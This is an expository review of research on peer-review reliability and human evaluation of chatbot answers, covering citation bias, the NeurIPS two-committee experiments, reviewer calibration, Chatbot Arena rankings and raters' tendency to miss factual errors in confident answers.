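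ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing service shared by computational linguistics conferences, goes further and carries the earlier reviews over to the resubmission. Its *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* tell area chairs to follow the link from a resubmission to its earlier version and to check, by default, that the same reviewers are assigned again. Those reviewers can judge well whether the authors have answered their objections, and the authors don't have to satisfy new reviewers with different tastes. But a reviewer who misunderstood the first version may defend that reading, so the second review is not an independent check.

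The case for disclosure is stronger when authors disclose a specific problem. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) tracks resubmissions of ICLR papers that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns, and includes interviews with authors. Authors had reason to make concessions while the reviewers could still influence the decision. After a rejection, those reviewers lost that influence, and the next ones might not notice the same problem. The paper therefore recommends that conferences require authors to disclose earlier flags. A new reviewer can check a specific concern, such as whether people consented to the use of their data, whereas "rejected by NeurIPS" gives the reviewer nothing to check. But the flag could still lower unrelated scores, much as the rejection note lowered scores for clarity.

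### Separating a citation from expertise

Authors can choose whom to cite more easily than they can change a paper's history. Researchers benefit from being cited because universities consider citations in hiring and promotion, so a reviewer may be kinder to a paper that cites them, perhaps without realising it. Any such effect is hard to isolate because cited reviewers are also more likely to be experts on the subject, and experts may be more lenient or stricter for unrelated reasons.

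Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023), in *Cite-seeing and reviewing*, studied this at ICML 2020, which had 4,991 submissions, and EC 2021, which had 496. Both conferences used double-blind review. The researchers kept only papers that had at least one reviewer whose work the paper cited and at least one whose work it did not. They then compared the two kinds of reviewer on the same paper:

*difference in scores = effect of being cited + (weights × differences in expertise, preference and seniority) + noise*

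The paper's quality cancels out, so the researchers did not need the noisy measure of quality that weakened the WSDM analysis. They measured expertise by asking reviewers how well they knew the subject. At ICML they also used reviewers' confidence and the overlap in wording between the submission and each reviewer's own papers. They measured preference from reviewers' bids, and seniority from each conference's existing division of reviewers into a more senior and a more junior group.

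For a stricter comparison at ICML, they matched pairs of reviewers on the same paper. Both reviewers had reported the same expertise and confidence, belonged to the same seniority group, and had similar bids and similar overlap in wording. Only 60 pairs met all these conditions.

A reviewer might also be right to mark down a paper because it ignores relevant work of theirs that other reviewers don't know about. The researchers checked for this by reading reviews and submissions. At EC, reviewers reported important missing references in 110 reviews, but in only three was the reviewer's own work missing in a way that justified a lower score. The researchers removed those papers, and three similar ones from the matched ICML comparison.

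| Comparison | Papers | Effect of being cited | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC, regression | 283 | +0.23 on a 5-point scale | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| ICML, regression | 1,031 | +0.16 on a 6-point scale | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| ICML, matched pairs | 60 | +0.42 on a 6-point scale | 0.10 to 0.73 |

Stelmakh and colleagues estimate that one extra point from a single reviewer improves a paper's position in the ranking by 11% on average. Citing a reviewer has a much smaller effect. At EC a citation added 0.23 points, so the expected improvement is about 2.5%. For ICML it is between about 2% and 5%, depending on the estimate. An author should expect little from adding one flattering reference, although it could decide the outcome for a borderline paper.

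The study is observational and may not account for every other explanation. Two reviewers can know a subject equally well and disagree about which approach to it is promising. Authors tend to cite people who share their approach, and those people may like the paper for that reason, even if it didn't cite them. None of the measures of expertise would capture this preference.

### Citations that arrive after the first review

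A larger study, *Are peer reviewers influenced by their work being cited?* (Barnett, 2025), found no such advantage in reviews of an article's first version. It compared cited and uncited reviewers of the same article, using 37,332 reviews from four journals that publish every version of an article along with its signed reviews. Cited reviewers had slightly lower odds of recommending approval for the first version (odds ratio 0.84, 99.4% interval 0.69 to 1.03) but higher odds for later versions (odds ratio 1.61, interval 1.16 to 2.23).

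Reviews of first versions match the conference reviews most closely, because the authors don't yet know who the reviewers are. The results may conflict because these journals ask reviewers to judge whether an article is sound, not whether it is new or exciting, which leaves less room for favouritism. Barnett also had no measure of how well each reviewer knew the article's subject. If experts are stricter and more likely to be cited, their strictness could hide a bias in favour of papers that cite them. The conference result therefore needs confirming elsewhere before anyone treats it as general.

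By the time authors write a later version, they know who is judging them, and reviewers may have asked for citations. Barnett looked at 441 cases in which the first version did not cite the reviewer and the reviewer's report mentioned their own articles. Reviewers approved 92% of the second versions that added a citation to their work and 76% of those that did not. Barnett thinks some reviewers treat approval as part of a transaction. That is plausible, but authors who added the citation may also have followed the reviewer's other advice more closely. He had not planned this comparison in advance, and unlike his main analysis, it did not compare reviewers of the same article.

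### Assigning reviewers with citations in mind

The simplest way to prevent citation bias would be to avoid reviewers whom the paper cites, but this would exclude many of the best-qualified people. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in the preprint of their study, point to an analysis of NeurIPS 2019 in which being cited by the paper was a good predictor of a high-quality review. They suggest instead giving each paper a similar number of reviewers it cites. The bias would then raise every paper's score by about the same amount, so it would have little effect on the ranking.

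Some papers cite nobody in the reviewer pool. At EC the organisers looked for cited reviewers, and 42% of submissions still had none. The policy could also encourage manipulation, because an author who knew about it could cite a sympathetic researcher in the hope of getting them as a reviewer.

They also suggest telling area chairs which reviewers the paper cites. This takes little effort and keeps the experts as reviewers, but the chair still can't tell whether a particular reviewer was generous or just liked the paper. Subtracting 0.23 points from every cited reviewer's score would lower scores that were already fair.

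Journals can act more directly when reviewers ask for citations. F1000, which publishes the four journals in Barnett's study, recently began checking reviews that contain three or more references to the reviewer's own articles. Barnett would also like software to flag every review that cites the reviewer's work, so that an editor can decide whether the request is reasonable. His most radical proposal is to hide the reference list until reviewers have given a first recommendation, then show it and ask whether they want to change anything. He would reserve this for consequential or controversial articles because of the extra work. Reviewers would also be unable to check on first reading whether the sources support the claims.

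## Two committees, the same papers: reviewers' own scales and tastes

One committee may reject a paper that another would accept. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS measured how often this happens by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), who ran the first experiment as programme chairs, review it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the second, which was five times as large, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

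In both years the chairs divided reviewers between the committees at random, and reviewers did not know that a paper had a second committee, though in 2014 the area chairs did. The conference took any paper that at least one committee accepted, unless it had a fatal flaw. The chance figures below assume that each committee accepted its actual share of papers but picked them at random.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
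|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Different decisions, by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| The same, by chance | 75% | 77.3% |

The committees did better than chance, but a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. The 2014 figure is imprecise because each committee accepted fewer than 50 papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would also have accepted between 38% and 64% of the first committee's choices. The 2021 result is much more precise. Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that the process had become noisier as submissions grew more than fivefold.

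### Agreement that comes from rejecting most papers

Agreement on 77% of papers is weaker evidence that two committees are reliable than it sounds, because most of that agreement is about rejections. Two committees that both reject most papers will often agree even if they choose at random. If each accepts a share *p* of the papers at random, they will disagree on 2*p*(1 − *p*) of them on average, which is 50% when *p* is one half but only 9.5% when *p* is 5%.

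In 2021, area chairs marked some decisions as ones that could go up or down, and picked a few accepted papers for talks or "spotlights". Beygelzimer and colleagues used these choices to work out what a stricter or more generous conference would have done.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Different decisions | By chance | Accepted papers the other committee rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks and spotlights only | 3.1% | 5.4% | 5.9% | 88.8% |
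| Without borderline acceptances | 16.0% | 20.3% | 26.9% | 63.2% |
| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 23.0% | 35.1% | 50.6% |
| With borderline rejections added | 34.4% | 29.4% | 45.1% | 42.7% |

In the first row, the committees agree on almost 95% of papers, but one chose 29 papers for talks and spotlights, the other chose 25, and only three were chosen by both. (The paper gives 5.8% as the disagreement for that row, but its counts give 48 of 882 papers, or 5.4%.) If NeurIPS accepted fewer papers, its choices would therefore be more arbitrary. The first row probably exaggerates this effect, because chairs also choose talks for their appeal to a broad audience.

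Withdrawn papers and uneven author responses slightly affect the figures from the 2021 experiment. Authors withdrew 118 papers after seeing their reviews, and the analysis counts each as a rejection by both committees. Excluding these papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, compared with 38.7% expected by chance. Some authors put more effort into answering the committee that seemed friendlier. In 50 cases they replied only to the committee that gave higher scores, but the conference accepted only two of those papers, so this can explain few of the 203 disagreements.

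Repeating a review with a second committee can reveal noise, but not a bias that both committees share. If both favoured papers with long reference lists, to use an example from Cortes and Lawrence, they would agree with each other and still choose badly.

### Errors, scales and tastes

Two reviewers can give the same paper different scores for several reasons. One may have missed a mistake in a proof or misread a table, which is random error. One may give higher scores in general, which is miscalibration. Or they may agree about the paper's strengths and weaknesses but weigh them differently, for example if only one of them forgives limited experiments in a novel paper.

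After the 2021 decisions, the organisers showed area chairs and their supervisors the other committee's reviews and asked for their views. Of the responses, 48% described a borderline paper with no real disagreement, 45% stood by their own committee's decision and 7% thought the other committee was right. In some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. Few respondents changed their minds, which suggests that such errors were not the main cause of the split decisions, though people are often reluctant to abandon their own decisions. The survey also covered only 99 of the 203 papers.

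The 2014 organisers fitted a model to their scores in which a reviewer's individual opinion of a paper explained about as much of the variance as the judgement its reviewers shared. Differences in generosity explained only 9%. Individual opinion combines error and taste, and a companion survey, which Beygelzimer and colleagues summarise, suggests that taste is a large part of it. When co-authors ranked their joint papers, they disagreed about a third of the time, compared with the half expected from guessing. They are unlikely to have misunderstood their own papers that often.

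However, the 2014 model overestimates agreement between committees. With three reviewers on each committee, its variances imply a correlation of about 0.75 between a paper's two average scores. At NeurIPS's acceptance rate, a second committee would then accept about 62% of the papers the first accepted, and Cortes and Lawrence found the same in a simulation. The actual correlation was 0.55, which implies that the second committee would accept about half of them, as it did. Cortes and Lawrence consider 0.55 consistent with their model because the model gives 0.50, but 0.50 is the correlation between two individual reviewers' scores, and averages of three should correlate more strongly.

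One possible explanation is that reviewers had discussed the papers, so some of their agreement came from influencing one another. The 2021 scores fit this idea. Discussion may bring the members of one committee closer together, but it barely raised the correlation between the two committees, from 0.575 to 0.586.

### Correcting for a reviewer's scale

Miscalibration seems the easiest of these problems to fix, because organisers can subtract each reviewer's mean score. Suppose reviewer 1 gives three papers 4, 5 and 6, and reviewer 2 gives three others 6, 7 and 8. Both sets of scores become −1, 0 and 1. If the organisers assigned papers at random, the two sets of papers should be equally good on average, and the correction rightly removes reviewer 2's two points of extra generosity. But if reviewer 2 received better papers, the correction erases a real difference, and a paper that deserved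 an 8 ends up level with one that deserved a 6.

Conferences want reviewers who know the subject, so they don't assign papers at random. In its 2014 instructions, NeurIPS told reviewers not to assume their papers were a representative sample, and not to balance high scores with low ones. Subtracting each reviewer's mean score imposes that balance anyway.

Random assignment would not be enough with only three papers per reviewer, because one reviewer can easily get better papers by luck. The 2014 variances show how much of a two-point gap to attribute to the reviewers' scales. The table also includes reviewers who read the same papers, so differences between papers cancel out.

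| What the two reviewers read | Best estimate of the difference in scale |
|---|---|
| 3 different papers each, assigned at random | 0.4 points |
| The same 3 papers | 0.7 points |
| 30 different papers each, assigned at random | 1.5 points |
| The same 30 papers | 1.7 points |

If two reviewers score three papers each, with none in common, subtracting their means corrects by two points when the evidence justifies less than half a point. Overlap between their papers helps, and it also protects against error when one reviewer has received better papers. The overlap can be indirect. If reviewer 1 shares a paper with reviewer 3, who shares another with reviewer 2, a model can compare all three. But if two groups of reviewers have no papers in common, you can't tell from the scores whether one group is more generous or just had better papers.

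Model-based calibration uses all these links at once and makes small corrections where there is little evidence. The 2014 organisers had about 6,000 scores from 1,474 reviewers, or roughly four each. They could not estimate each reviewer's generosity separately with any confidence, so they assumed that generosity followed a bell curve across reviewers and estimated the curve's width.

Under the 2014 model, perfect calibration, which means knowing exactly how generous each reviewer was, would raise the expected correlation between two three-reviewer committees only from 0.72 to 0.75. Adding a fourth reviewer to each committee, without calibration, would raise it to 0.77.

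Other results on calibration are mixed. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) simulated 100 reviewers with fixed, linear scales and three papers each, and found that subtracting each reviewer's mean and dividing by the spread of their scores can reduce errors significantly. *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews* allowed for more complicated scales, and its method beat simple averaging, though the data were synthetic. *Peer-review under review* (2018), a study of telescope proposals at the European Southern Observatory, found in simulations that calibration did not significantly improve agreement between panels, and concluded that it matters only when the observatory merges lists graded by different panels.

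Real reviewers may also use their scales unevenly. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine one reviewer whose 0.2 and 0.3 correspond to another's 0.1 and 0.9, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't align their scores. They also quote John Langford, who chaired the ICML conference in 2012 and found reviewer normalisation "significantly harmful" when he tried it.

Asking reviewers for rankings instead of scores avoids the problem of scales but loses information. A reviewer who reads three weak papers must still put one first, and a reviewer with one paper has nothing to rank. Wang and Shah prove that scores remain useful even if all we know about each reviewer's scale is that better papers get higher scores. Suppose paper A is better than paper B, and reviewer 1 would give them 6 and 5, while reviewer 2 would give them 8 and 7. Each reviewer is randomly assigned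 a different one of the two papers. If reviewer 1 gets A, the scores are 6 for A and 7 for B, so the worse paper leads by one point. If reviewer 2 gets A, the scores are 8 for A and 5 for B, so the better paper leads by three.

Whatever scales the reviewers use, the better paper leads by more under one assignment of papers to reviewers than the worse paper ever leads under the other. A rule that usually picks the higher score, and does so more often when the gap is larger, therefore does better than a coin toss. Wang and Shah also prove that no rule can guarantee an improvement without involving some chance. The improvement may be tiny, and few authors would accept a decision made partly by chance.

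Lu and Kong (2023), in *Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior*, propose asking each reviewer to predict the other reviewers' scores, and using the predictions to correct the actual scores. The method needs no record of past reviews, and it is meant to correct both noise and shared biases, such as those caused by an author's name or a long proof. In theory, it ranks papers correctly if there are enough reviewers. But it assumes that reviewers' predictions reflect the influences on the scores, and reviewers may be as unaware of those influences as most of the students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment were.

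### One set of weights for all reviewers

Calibration cannot help when reviewers disagree about what makes a good paper. In 2013 the organisers of AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, tried to settle this with a rule meant to favour exciting but imperfect papers. They told reviewers to give a "strong accept" to any paper with a 5 or 6 out of 6 on at least one of eight criteria and no 1 on any. Clarity was one of the criteria, so a dull but very clearly written paper could qualify. Many reviewers ignored the instructions.

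In *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018) learn the rule from the reviews instead. Each review scores the paper on criteria such as originality and technical quality, and gives an overall score. The method has three steps.

1. Find one function, *f*, that turns criteria scores into an overall score and comes as close as possible to the overall scores that reviewers actually gave. The only restriction is that a paper scoring at least as high as another on every criterion cannot get a lower overall score.
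2. Replace the overall score in each review with the one that *f* gives for that reviewer's criteria scores.
3. Give each paper the median of its new overall scores.

"As close as possible" means minimising the sum of |*y* − *f*(*x*)| over all reviews, where *x* is the criteria scores and *y* is the reviewer's overall score. For example, three reviewers might all give a paper 9 for originality and 5 for technical quality, but overall scores of 8, 7 and 3. If no other reviews affect the result, *f* assigns 7 to that combination, because the median minimises the sum of absolute differences. The third reviewer's 3 becomes a 7, which keeps their opinion of the paper's originality and technical quality but removes their unusual weighting of the two.

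Nobody knows the correct weights, so the researchers chose this measure of closeness by setting three conditions for a fair method. If all reviewers give a paper the same overall score, the method should give it that score too. If one paper's overall scores, put in order, are each at least as high as another's, its result should be at least as high. No reviewer should be able to pull the result towards their own view by exaggerating. The researchers proved that, within the family of measures they considered, only the sum of absolute differences meets all three conditions. Squared differences fail the last one. If two reviewers give a paper 1 and 0, the result is 0.5, but the first reviewer could raise it to 1 by claiming a score of 2.

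The researchers tried the method on 9,197 reviews from IJCAI 2017. Technical quality and significance strongly affected the overall score, while writing and relevance mattered only when they were very good or very bad. The method chose 79.2% of the papers the conference had accepted, so it would have replaced about 135 of 649. Differing weights did not necessarily decide those 135 cases, because the real decisions also drew on discussion and area chairs' judgement. There is no independent evidence that the new selection was better, though Noothigattu and colleagues believe it was, because it reflects the opinion of the whole community.

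Barceló, Duarte and colleagues (2022), in *No Agreement Without Loss*, object that the median ignores too much. Overall scores of 8, 8, 3 and 8 give the same result as 8, 8, 9 and 8, although the second paper clearly did better. But they prove that any method that always rewards a paper for better scores, changes smoothly with the scores and respects unanimous verdicts must give some reviewer a reason to exaggerate.

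Their other objection is more serious in practice. The proof that reviewers can't gain by exaggerating assumes that everyone gives a paper identical criteria scores. Real reviewers' scores differ, and Barceló and colleagues show that a dishonest reviewer could then gain a lot from a tiny change. The halo effect distorts even honest reviewers' scores. Someone who dislikes a paper for its thin experiments may also mark down its originality, and the method doesn't correct that score.

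The organisers of AAAI 2022 used the method more cautiously, to identify reviews whose overall score did not fit their criteria scores. A person can then ask whether the reviewer had a good reason, such as a flaw that none of the criteria covers.

A common set of weights would also make different conferences reject the same kinds of paper. Suppose one committee in four would accept a bold paper with weak experiments. Such a paper, submitted to three conferences, has a 58% chance of at least one acceptance. If every committee adopts the majority's weights, that chance may fall to zero. Cortes and Lawrence similarly argue that, since committees will make mistakes, it can be better if they don't all make the same ones.

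### Chatbot users who disagree with the ranking

A similar problem arises when one ranking of language models combines many people's tastes. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare two models' answers to their question and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the models from everyone's votes. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) studied a public dataset of Arena votes from 2023, using only the 115 users, out of 13,383, who had voted at least 25 times. They made a personal ranking of up to 20 models for each user and measured its correlation with the overall ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

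The average correlation was 0.43 when they used Elo scores, which change a little after each vote, and 0.04 when they used a Bradley-Terry model, which fits all of a user's votes together. With Bradley-Terry, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that many people have fundamentally different preferences, and that a single ranking misleads most of them.

The personal rankings are too noisy to support such a strong conclusion. Users asked 59 different questions on average, so each of the 20 models appeared in only about six of a typical user's votes. If everybody preferred a certain model's answers 60% of the time, it would still win three or fewer of its six votes in about 46% of the personal rankings, and so look mediocre or worse in them. Low correlations would be common even if all 115 users had identical tastes.

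The same votes give a correlation of 0.43 with Elo and 0.04 with Bradley-Terry, which also points to a problem with the data or the method. One explanation is that Bradley-Terry gives extreme scores to models with only a few one-sided results, while Elo keeps them near their starting point. This is more likely than Gârbacea and colleagues' view that Bradley-Terry picks up individual preferences that Elo smooths away, because if most users' preferences were unrelated to the overall ranking, Elo should not find a clear positive correlation either.

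In one test, users' topics and writing styles helped predict their personal rankings. This is better evidence that tastes differ, because pure noise would not be predictable in this way. Compared with assuming that everyone has the average ranking, using these features reduced the prediction error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry. However, the researchers tested the predictions on only 18 users and chose the design of their prediction models by how well it worked on those same users, so the improvement looks larger than it would be for new users.

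For a more direct test, similar to the NeurIPS experiment, researchers could split each user's votes into two halves, make a ranking from each, and check whether the first half predicts the second better than other people's votes do. If it does, the user has a stable taste. If not, the overall ranking is the best available guide for that user too.

### When a taste is a bias

Tastes surely differ to some extent, and averaging ratings can then favour a model that is nobody's first choice. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are programmers who want short answers with code, and half are novelists who want long, inventive ones. Programmers rate model A at 9, model B at 2 and model C at 6. Novelists rate A at 2, B at 9 and C at 6. Model C has the highest average, 6.0 against 5.5 for each of the others, although every user rates another model higher.

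Users can avoid this by choosing different models, and Gârbacea and colleagues suggest separate rankings for different kinds of user. A conference must accept or reject each paper, so it has to combine its reviewers' tastes. It can still use different weights for different fields, and Noothigattu and colleagues suggest learning separate functions for, say, theoretical and applied researchers.

Whether a taste counts as a bias depends on what the rating should measure. A proof's validity doesn't depend on who reads it, so a reviewer who trusts a proof because of its elegant notation is making an error. If many reviewers share that tendency, it is a bias. But if the rating should measure how well an assistant suits a particular person, that person's preference for short answers should count, even if millions of others share it.

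Many ratings combine both kinds of question. A user may vote for an answer partly because it is brief and partly because it sounds confident. One way to separate the two is to tell people what influenced them and ask whether they stand by their choice. Someone who likes brevity will probably keep their vote, while someone who learns that the confident answer was wrong probably won't.

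## Confident answers and missed factual errors

A rater comparing two chatbot answers can see immediately which one sounds more confident, but checking the dates and dosages takes more work. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, suspected that paid raters would rely on what is easy to see and overlook factual errors. They tested this in two experiments with models available in 2023.

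### What an overall score leaves out

For the first experiment, the researchers collected 900 texts. Four language models wrote most of them in response to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and the rest were reference texts from the same sources. One group of crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A different group checked the same texts for ten types of error, including factual errors, refusals of reasonable requests, and inconsistency (misrepresenting information in the request).

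A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller effects. Four types had no effect, but they were so rare that the experiment provides little evidence of how much raters mind them.

Some evidence suggests that raters miss factual errors rather than forgive them. The crowdworkers who checked for errors agreed least about factual ones (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) and most about refusals (0.94), which are easy to see. The overall scores they gave after checking correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than the other group's scores did. People seem to penalise errors more when they are asked to look for them, although they may also adjust the overall score to match the boxes they have just ticked.

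### Answers to the wrong question

To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes replaced one of the two answers with the same model's answer to a different request. Crowdworkers rated the misplaced answer lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading the answers.

Raters also marked answers paired with the wrong question as less factual and more self-contradictory. A correct recipe is still correct under a question about changing a tyre, and the instructions told raters to pass such answers on factuality. Hosking and colleagues think raters' first impressions caused the lower marks, which would make this another halo effect.

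The marks for contradiction are better evidence than the marks for factuality. A crowdworker might have checked a news summary's facts against the article in the request, and a summary of a different article would fail that check. This misunderstanding could explain the marks for factuality but not those for contradiction, because whether a text contradicts itself doesn't depend on the request.

### Assertive and cautious answers

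In the second experiment, the researchers gave five models hidden instructions about style and collected 1,500 answers. One instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to sound uncertain and unfamiliar with the topic. Two more asked for simple or complex language. Because these instructions might also change how many mistakes a model makes, the researchers themselves annotated 300 examples for each type of error and used the results as an estimate of the truth. The table leaves out refusals.

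| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: crowdworkers | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers under every instruction, and the difference was largest for assertive answers. Of the five sets, crowdworkers found the most factual errors in the cautious answers, where the researchers found the fewest. Complex language made little difference to how many factual errors crowdworkers reported.

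A lack of time or knowledge can't explain everything that crowdworkers missed. Needless repetition is visible on the page, but crowdworkers found it in 1.2% of assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%.

The researchers' percentages come from small samples. They match 6 factual errors in 48 cautious answers and 14 in 57 assertive ones, and chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten. But even if cautious and assertive answers were really wrong equally often, there would still be a case for bias, because crowdworkers reported three times as many factual errors in the cautious ones.

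The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The answers left after removing refusals may have been to easier requests, and they tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. These differences could explain why the researchers found fewer errors in them, but not why the crowdworkers found more.

Another weakness is that the researchers served as the experts. They knew the hypothesis and could recognise the tone of every answer, so they may have checked the assertive ones more closely for errors, and they concede that their ratings are not strictly unbiased. A more basic problem is that each instruction produced a new text, so the content changed along with the tone. The experiment with Vernon Smith's name avoided this by using the same manuscript throughout. Assertive answers may contain errors that are harder to spot, such as precise but incorrect figures.

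Across the answers, ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Different people supplied the two ratings, so a single rater's halo effect can't have caused the correlation. However, the people rating assertiveness judged how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, and good answers tend to be persuasive. The cautious instruction also produced the worst-rated answers, which would create some correlation even if raters didn't care about tone. If raters do reward confidence, training on their ratings could make models more persuasive without making them more correct.

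### When a hedge is useful evidence

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested the effect of tone separately from content. They showed bilingual people difficult geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on emphatic openings about 65% of the time. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely most on plain answers, less on emphatic ones and least on hedged ones.

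The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. The same people relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, perhaps because hedges are so common in Japanese that they convey less doubt. A company that collects ratings in several languages could therefore find a different bias in each.

In tests by Rathi and colleagues, GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it was emphatic, and about 15% of its emphatic answers were wrong. Two Llama 3.1 models were no more accurate when emphatic. A confident tone was therefore weak evidence that these models were right. Trusting confident answers would be sensible, as a form of accurate statistical discrimination, if models sounded confident only when they were right. The three models tested date from 2024, and a better-calibrated model's tone would be more informative.

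*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that the effect of hedging depends heavily on which statements are hedged. When the researchers hedged all the incorrect statements and no others, people's acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones did not change significantly. When the AI's own uncertainty determined the hedges, 13 of the 42 hedges were on correct statements. Acceptance of the incorrect statements it flagged fell from 57% to 41%. This drop was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect.

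A user with no time to check an answer can reasonably take a well-placed hedge as a warning. A rater whose job is to find errors can use the hedge as a hint about where to look, but needs to check the confident statements too.

### Experts who miss errors

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) tested whether experts do much better than the crowdworkers of 2023, who had little training. It used 541 answers that three models released in 2025 gave to medical questions. Medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers read the answers section by section and marked any errors. General practitioners and fact-checkers then reviewed 834 sections, nearly all of them chosen because the first raters disagreed with one another or with an AI judge.

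An individual first-round rater found only 21% of the sections that the general practitioners judged faulty. AI researchers found 37%, students 22% and medical professionals 12%. The students and AI researchers had to look up at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on memory. This may explain the surprising order, but Cecil and Freedman did not assign answers to the groups at random, so the professionals may have had harder ones.

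The true miss rates are probably somewhat lower. The second-round reviewers saw comments pointing out possible errors, and some counted faults such as bad citations, which the first raters did not have to check. When two fact-checkers judged the same section, they also reached different verdicts a third of the time. Still, these problems don't explain all the misses, because in 35% of their judgements the general practitioners identified a major error before reading any comments.

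Scientific reviewers also miss errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers, who found 2.6 on average. In another test, 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results of a made-up manuscript failed to support its conclusions, according to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*.

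### Separate questions and separate raters

Rating each criterion separately makes errors visible in the data, whereas an overall mark can hide them completely. Cecil and Freedman found that most of the longer medical answers with the highest possible average for accuracy contained at least one faulty section. But raters may not judge criteria independently even when asked about each one separately, as the misplaced answers showed, and the medical raters still missed most errors when they went through each section in turn.

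Using different raters for different criteria would stop a low mark for relevance from affecting the mark for factuality. Hosking and colleagues did not test this, because the same person checked each text for every type of error. Using different raters would not remove the effect of tone, since the person checking the facts would still read the assertive wording.

One solution would be to give the person checking the facts only the claim, in neutral words. They would then judge "the bridge opened in 1932" whether the model had written "definitely" or "I think". Someone else would have to judge whether the model's confidence was justified, because a hedged mistake does less harm than an emphatic one. *MetaFaith* (2025) tells raters to judge how well an assistant expresses uncertainty and to ignore whether its answers are correct. The misplaced answers are a reason to doubt that raters can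 follow such an instruction.

### Time, tools and training

Hosking and colleagues told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but paid £0.60 for each pair of answers. At the median rate of just over £13 an hour, workers had less than three minutes to read a request and two answers, check the facts and look for several other types of error. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers spent about 2.4 minutes on a single sentence written by Google's Gemini. They could research it online, and 75.1% of their verdicts were correct. The two results aren't directly comparable, but giving workers more time per claim is an obvious thing to try.

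Tools help if they show evidence and leave the verdict to the rater. Jain and colleagues found that search results and quoted evidence improved accuracy, but showing an AI's verdict and confidence made people rely too much on the AI. But as raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check answers about science articles. Those who saw three relevant passages were about as accurate as those who had the full article, and faster. Those who saw an AI's explanation were also fast but missed more errors. This was a harsh test of explanations, because the researchers had asked the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones.

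An answer key makes it even easier to judge whether answers are correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two raters with a key agreed on the correctness of 92.5% of answers. They agreed much less on how hedged the answers were until they reread the definitions and scored the hedging again, after which they agreed completely. Clear definitions therefore matter too. An answer key is only possible for questions whose answers someone already knows.

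The evidence for training is weaker. Short courses have improved peer reviews only briefly or not at all, according to *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training*. Selecting good raters may work better than training raters. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers tested 230 people on finding errors and invited only the best 50 to do the main task.

### Why a majority vote can hide errors

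Adding raters can help catch errors, but not if the majority decides. Suppose each rater independently catches 20% of errors. A majority of three will catch only about 10%, because two people must notice the same error, whereas 49% of the errors will be noticed by at least one of the three. Raters often notice different errors. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two people marked errors in the same texts, and the overlap between their marks was only 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when partial matches counted.

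This also affects how to read the 2023 results. Hosking and colleagues combined four ratings of each answer by majority in their first experiment and used a similar method in the second. Based on the table, if crowdworkers worked independently and never flagged a correct answer, each one would have caught about 18% of the factual errors in assertive answers and 55% of those in cautious ones. Individual crowdworkers therefore probably caught a larger share of the errors than the table shows, but the difference between the two kinds of answer remains large.

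A majority vote works better when most raters are right about most items. It raised accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6% in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. Errors that most people miss are better caught by collecting every suspicion and having someone investigate. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a second check of this kind, in which researchers reviewed possible errors suggested by an AI. They found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that earlier raters had passed as consistent with their sources.

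### Seeded items with known errors

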